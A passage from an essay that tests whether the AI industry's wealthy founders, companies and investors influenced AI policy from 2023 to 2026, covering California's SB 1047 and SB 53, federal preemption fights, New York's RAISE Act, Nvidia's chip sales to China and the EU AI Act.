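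The example also shows why Enns has not persuaded everybody. At the same level of support among the poor, the policies that the rich like more pass three times as often. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in a blog post, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), asking whether the political conclusion had changed much, since it still seemed to him that rich people rule. Enns replied that officials could not track which income group liked a policy slightly more, so something else must explain the difference. He also doubts that the difference benefits the affluent. In 1981, for example, only 24% of them wanted to supply weapons to China, but the policy was more likely to pass because that was twice the share among the poor.

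Gilens's 90th income percentile is also far below the AI elite. Enns notes that it meant a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires held much of the influence they had detected, but they could not test this with their data.

The figures on business lobbies are more relevant to AI companies. When Enns treated the public as a single group, he found that public support, the positions of business groups and those of mass-membership groups such as unions all predicted what passed. His estimates were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for the mass groups, and the gap between the first two could be due to chance. So business lobbies probably matter about as much as public opinion does, at least on proposals that pollsters asked about,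 since neither dataset includes any others.

In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. When affluent people disagreed with the voters of a senator's own party, senators mostly sided with their party's voters.

### What technology founders want

Researchers know more about the opinions of technology founders than about those of most rich people. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of founders and chief executives from a professional database of technology companies. The survey received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and most respondents were millionaires.

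Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. They favoured higher taxes on people earning more than $1 million a year (83%) and universal healthcare even if it raised taxes (82%). Only 23.5% agreed with a description of a libertarian society, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors. But their views on regulation were close to those of the Republican donors. Some 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted unions to have less influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi firm. No other group in the study combined these views.

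Self-interest explains only part of this. Broockman and colleagues found that Stanford computer science students who were likely to join the industry already held many of the same opinions, while biology students did not. They suggest that the industry attracts people who think well of markets and entrepreneurs. Some founders have proposed taxing AI companies while opposing licences for them, and they may sincerely hold both views.

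The survey predates ChatGPT and did not cover AI. Its typical respondent ran a company of about 100 people, and the richest people in technology have since moved towards the Republicans. But its results suggest that founders will resist regulation more reliably than they resist taxes. If the AI elite usually gets its way, AI rules are therefore likely to be weak or absent.

Four groups of decisions since 2023 provide a test of whether wealthy interests influenced AI policy. An official's decision is evidence of influence if it moved towards what a company or investor had asked for and the other explanations are weak. If the official already wanted the same thing, the decision shows only that they agreed.

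### California's two safety bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

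Leading AI companies, investors and researchers disagreed about SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, though he called it a tough decision, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and Wiener made many of them in August. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

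This is good evidence of influence. The drafts from before and after Anthropic's letter are both public, and Wiener said he had accepted amendments to address the concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic used its influence to weaken the bill, then more or less supported it.

It is harder to tell how much the industry influenced the veto of SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom rejected it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when small ones could be just as dangerous in the wrong setting. He also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and opponents had warned him for months that the bill would drive such companies away. But Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it, as did academics who feared for open research,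 and some of these people had no commercial interest in the outcome. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not just doing whatever the industry wanted. The companies probably helped to defeat the bill, but nobody can say whether it would have become law without their opposition.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise him. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047 and whose start-up, World Labs, had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. The group recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

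SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no general duty of care. Anthropic endorsed it. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups still objected, mainly because they wanted a single federal rule.

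The 2025 outcome therefore satisfied people who opposed a strict state law, but not those who opposed any state law at all. The industry can be credited with at most the difference between the two bills, and some of that difference is due to the academics' report. Li's stake is a reason to examine that report closely, though her co-leaders, from Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, had no comparable stake and signed the same advice.

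### The campaign to override state laws

Laws like California's gave AI companies a reason to seek preemption, and they have tried more than once to get it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban, while Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times that it was far too blunt.

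On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed it, as had children's charities and Tennessee musicians, who feared losing a state law against AI imitations of their voices. The vote was a heavy defeat for the industry, but the margin exaggerates it. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it because a compromise to shorten it to five years had just collapsed. Many senators still wanted a federal standard.

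Supporters of preemption failed again in the autumn, when they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. Under the order, states that kept those laws could also lose some broadband funding. David Sacks, then still at the White House, led the work.

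The order is evidence of influence, because officials did through the president what Congress had twice refused to do. But Sacks was both an investor and an official, so it makes little sense to ask whether the industry had persuaded the government. Trump had also complained about state AI rules in July, when he published his AI plan. The order could not cancel a state law, since only Congress or a court can do that.

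Trump's order did not deter New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the RAISE Act a little over a week later. The legislature had passed the act in June 2025, and before signing it Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The agreed version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

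Technology lobbyists failed to prevent the law, but they had asked Hochul for a weaker one and she delivered it. She also had her own reason for the changes, since two large states are better placed to resist a federal challenge if their rules match. Either reason would have led to the same text, so it is unclear from the text which mattered more.

In 2026 the contest moved back to Congress, where members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The most detailed came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)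 describes a 269-page text that would have frozen state laws on AI development and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. In September senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

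Under these drafts, companies would accept federal oversight in exchange for states losing some of their powers. Companies and safety advocates disagreed about the terms. In October, Politico published a leaked confidential draft that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress, which revealed the terms the company was willing to accept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

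Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine the models and have 72 hours after finishing to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove its case to a court. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

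Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, known by then as the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. His argument is supported by the bill's wording, which lets the government act only when the danger is "imminent". If a new model made it slightly easier for thousands of people to build a biological weapon, the expected harm could be enormous, but the government would have no grounds to act because no evaluator could point to an attack that was about to happen.

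Anthropic defended the draft by saying it followed a policy framework the company had been promoting openly since June. The draft's numerical thresholds also mirror those in SB 53, which safety advocates supported. But SB 53 uses them to decide what a company must report and plan for, while the draft would have used them to limit what the government could forbid. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

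The leak is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's public calls for regulation were insincere, because in private it was also asking for a regulator of some kind. It is equally a reason not to take those calls at face value, because the company had given $40 million to a group known for fighting preemption while itself circulating a bill that included some preemption. The group would accept preemption by a comprehensive federal law, so the two positions are consistent only if Anthropic's draft was comprehensive enough, which its critics denied.

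By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI laws, though the president, OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest AI investors all wanted some version of one. It had also not passed a safety law for advanced models, so companies faced fewer federal duties than most voters wanted. A company that prefers no rules can get what it wants from Congress if Congress does nothing, while one that wants Congress to stop the states needs it to act, which is harder. Branham and colleagues found the same advantage for the status quo in older policies.

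### Nvidia and chip sales to China

The American government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to keep them from China's armed forces and laboratories. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argued throughout 2025 that the controls had failed. He said they had cost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and pushed Chinese firms to build their own chips, and that America would do better to keep those firms dependent on Nvidia's. Sacks made the same argument from inside the White House.

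Nvidia's campaign began badly. In April 2025 NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Six days later Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed the restriction after all. The restriction cost the company $4.5 billion in unsold stock and other charges.

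Nvidia got more of what it wanted after that. In May the Trump administration scrapped a rule from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency that would have capped chip sales to most countries. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule. In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that it would be able to sell the H20 in China again. In August Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. In December he said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200, but not its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

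Anthropic, by contrast, argued for tighter controls, and Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Both stood to benefit because they were buying as many chips as they could. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal, and Congress left it out of the defence bill that December.

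This is the strongest case of influence among the four. The administration imposed a restriction in April and lifted it in July, soon after a meeting with Huang, who had asked for the change. By Trump's own account, he and Huang bargained over the terms. The main rival explanation is the trade war. China had cut supplies of rare earths, the metals that American factories need for magnets, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that lifting the H20 restriction was part of a deal to restore them. If so, Trump might have lifted the restriction without Huang's help. The trade war would explain the H200 decision less well, because by then the rare-earth truce was already in place and Congress was moving towards tighter controls.

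Nvidia got the policy it wanted, but this did not secure it the Chinese market. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had still earned nothing from H200 sales in China and did not know whether the Chinese government would allow the chips in. In January 2026, a House committee had advanced a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

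A government can also follow a company's advice because the advice is right. If export controls do speed up China's own chip industry, Huang's advice was well informed, even though he had a financial stake in it. Chinese laboratories have complained that a shortage of chips holds them back, which suggests that the controls had some effect. Neither effect settles whether selling the chips was wise, and the people who know the most about demand for Nvidia's chips mostly work at Nvidia.

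### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. In 2022 OpenAI had urged officials not to treat such systems as high-risk in themselves, and the final law put them in a separate category with lighter duties. This may reflect OpenAI's argument, but it was also a sensible way to regulate a model that writes both poems and medical advice.

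The hardest lobbying came in November 2023, near the end of the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had pressed for this, and Cédric O lobbied on Mistral's behalf. The French and German governments also wanted national champions to compete with the Americans, so they needed little persuading.

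The attempt mostly failed, because the December 2023 deal kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Developers of the largest models, which the law defines mainly by the computing power used in training, must also assess and reduce serious risks. Mistral's side got two concessions. Openly released models are exempt from some of the paperwork, and the computing threshold was so high that few models exceeded it at the time.

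In July 2025, a month before these duties were due to take effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused to sign. From August 2026, the law lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

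The companies did better on another part of the Act. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 and August 2028. Businesses and the American government had asked for more time, but officials with no interest in pleasing Meta also had reasons to want the delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and several member states had not yet appointed regulators. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had also been warning since 2024 that over-regulation was hurting the economy.

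The EU's rules for the AI models that Altman and Amodei sell took effect on time. The delay to other parts of the law mostly helps firms that use such models to make decisions about people, many of which are European banks, employers and manufacturers. Some press coverage missed this distinction and reported that Europe was retreating from its AI law.

### Who got what

| Decision | What members of the AI elite wanted | Result | Reading |
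|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | Anthropic: narrower liability | Wiener narrowed it | Influence |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz: no law. Musk: a law | Veto | Influence likely, but others also opposed the bill |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Anthropic: sign it. Andreessen Horowitz: no state law | Signed | Agreement with Anthropic, failure for opponents |
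| Ten-year ban on state laws, July 2025 | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz: pass it. Amodei: reject it | Removed, 99 to 1 | Failure |
| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | Sacks and other investors: curb the states | Signed, but cannot cancel a state law | Influence, with limited effect |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Investors: no law. Large developers: a milder one | Signed in a milder form | Failure to stop it, some influence on the text |
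| Federal preemption, 2026 | Almost all: yes, on different terms | No law by early December | Failure so far |
| H20 and H200 sales, 2025 | Nvidia: allow them. Anthropic: forbid them | Allowed, for a share of revenue | Influence, though China bought little |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Mistral: codes instead of rules, then a pause | Binding rules, on time | Failure, with two concessions |
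| EU delay of high-risk rules, 2026 | Companies of many kinds: more time | 12 to 16 months more | Mostly agreement |

In five of the ten rows, members of the AI elite wanted different things, so one of them was likely to win whatever happened. A critic who counted Newsom's veto as a victory for Andreessen and Newsom's signing of SB 53 as a victory for Amodei would conclude that billionaires always win. That claim can be tested only if someone names the company and its request beforehand. By that standard, Nvidia did well, Andreessen Horowitz and Mistral had mixed results, and Anthropic got its way on state laws but lost on chips.

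The founders' survey predicted weak regulation, which is roughly what happened in the United States, but it did not predict that some founders would ask for rules. Anthropic asked for real but limited duties, and each law that passed was about as strict as Anthropic said it could accept. Anthropic may have unusual influence, or it may be good at judging what a legislature will pass and endorsing it shortly before. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when the bill was already close to its final form.

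Companies did best when one person made the decision. Newsom, Hochul and Trump each gave them something that a legislature had refused or would probably have refused, and the delayed testing order of May 2026 fits this pattern. They did worst in recorded votes, where 99 senators had to answer to governors and parents as well as donors. A single official is easier to persuade and to reach in private. But governors and presidents also get the blame when employers leave or a trade deal fails, so they might lean towards business even if nobody lobbied them.

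Ten decisions is a small sample, and all of them became famous because people fought over them. The sample leaves out proposals that legislators quietly dropped, and the many state laws on deepfakes, chatbots and children that passed in these years while the largest companies were occupied with other issues.
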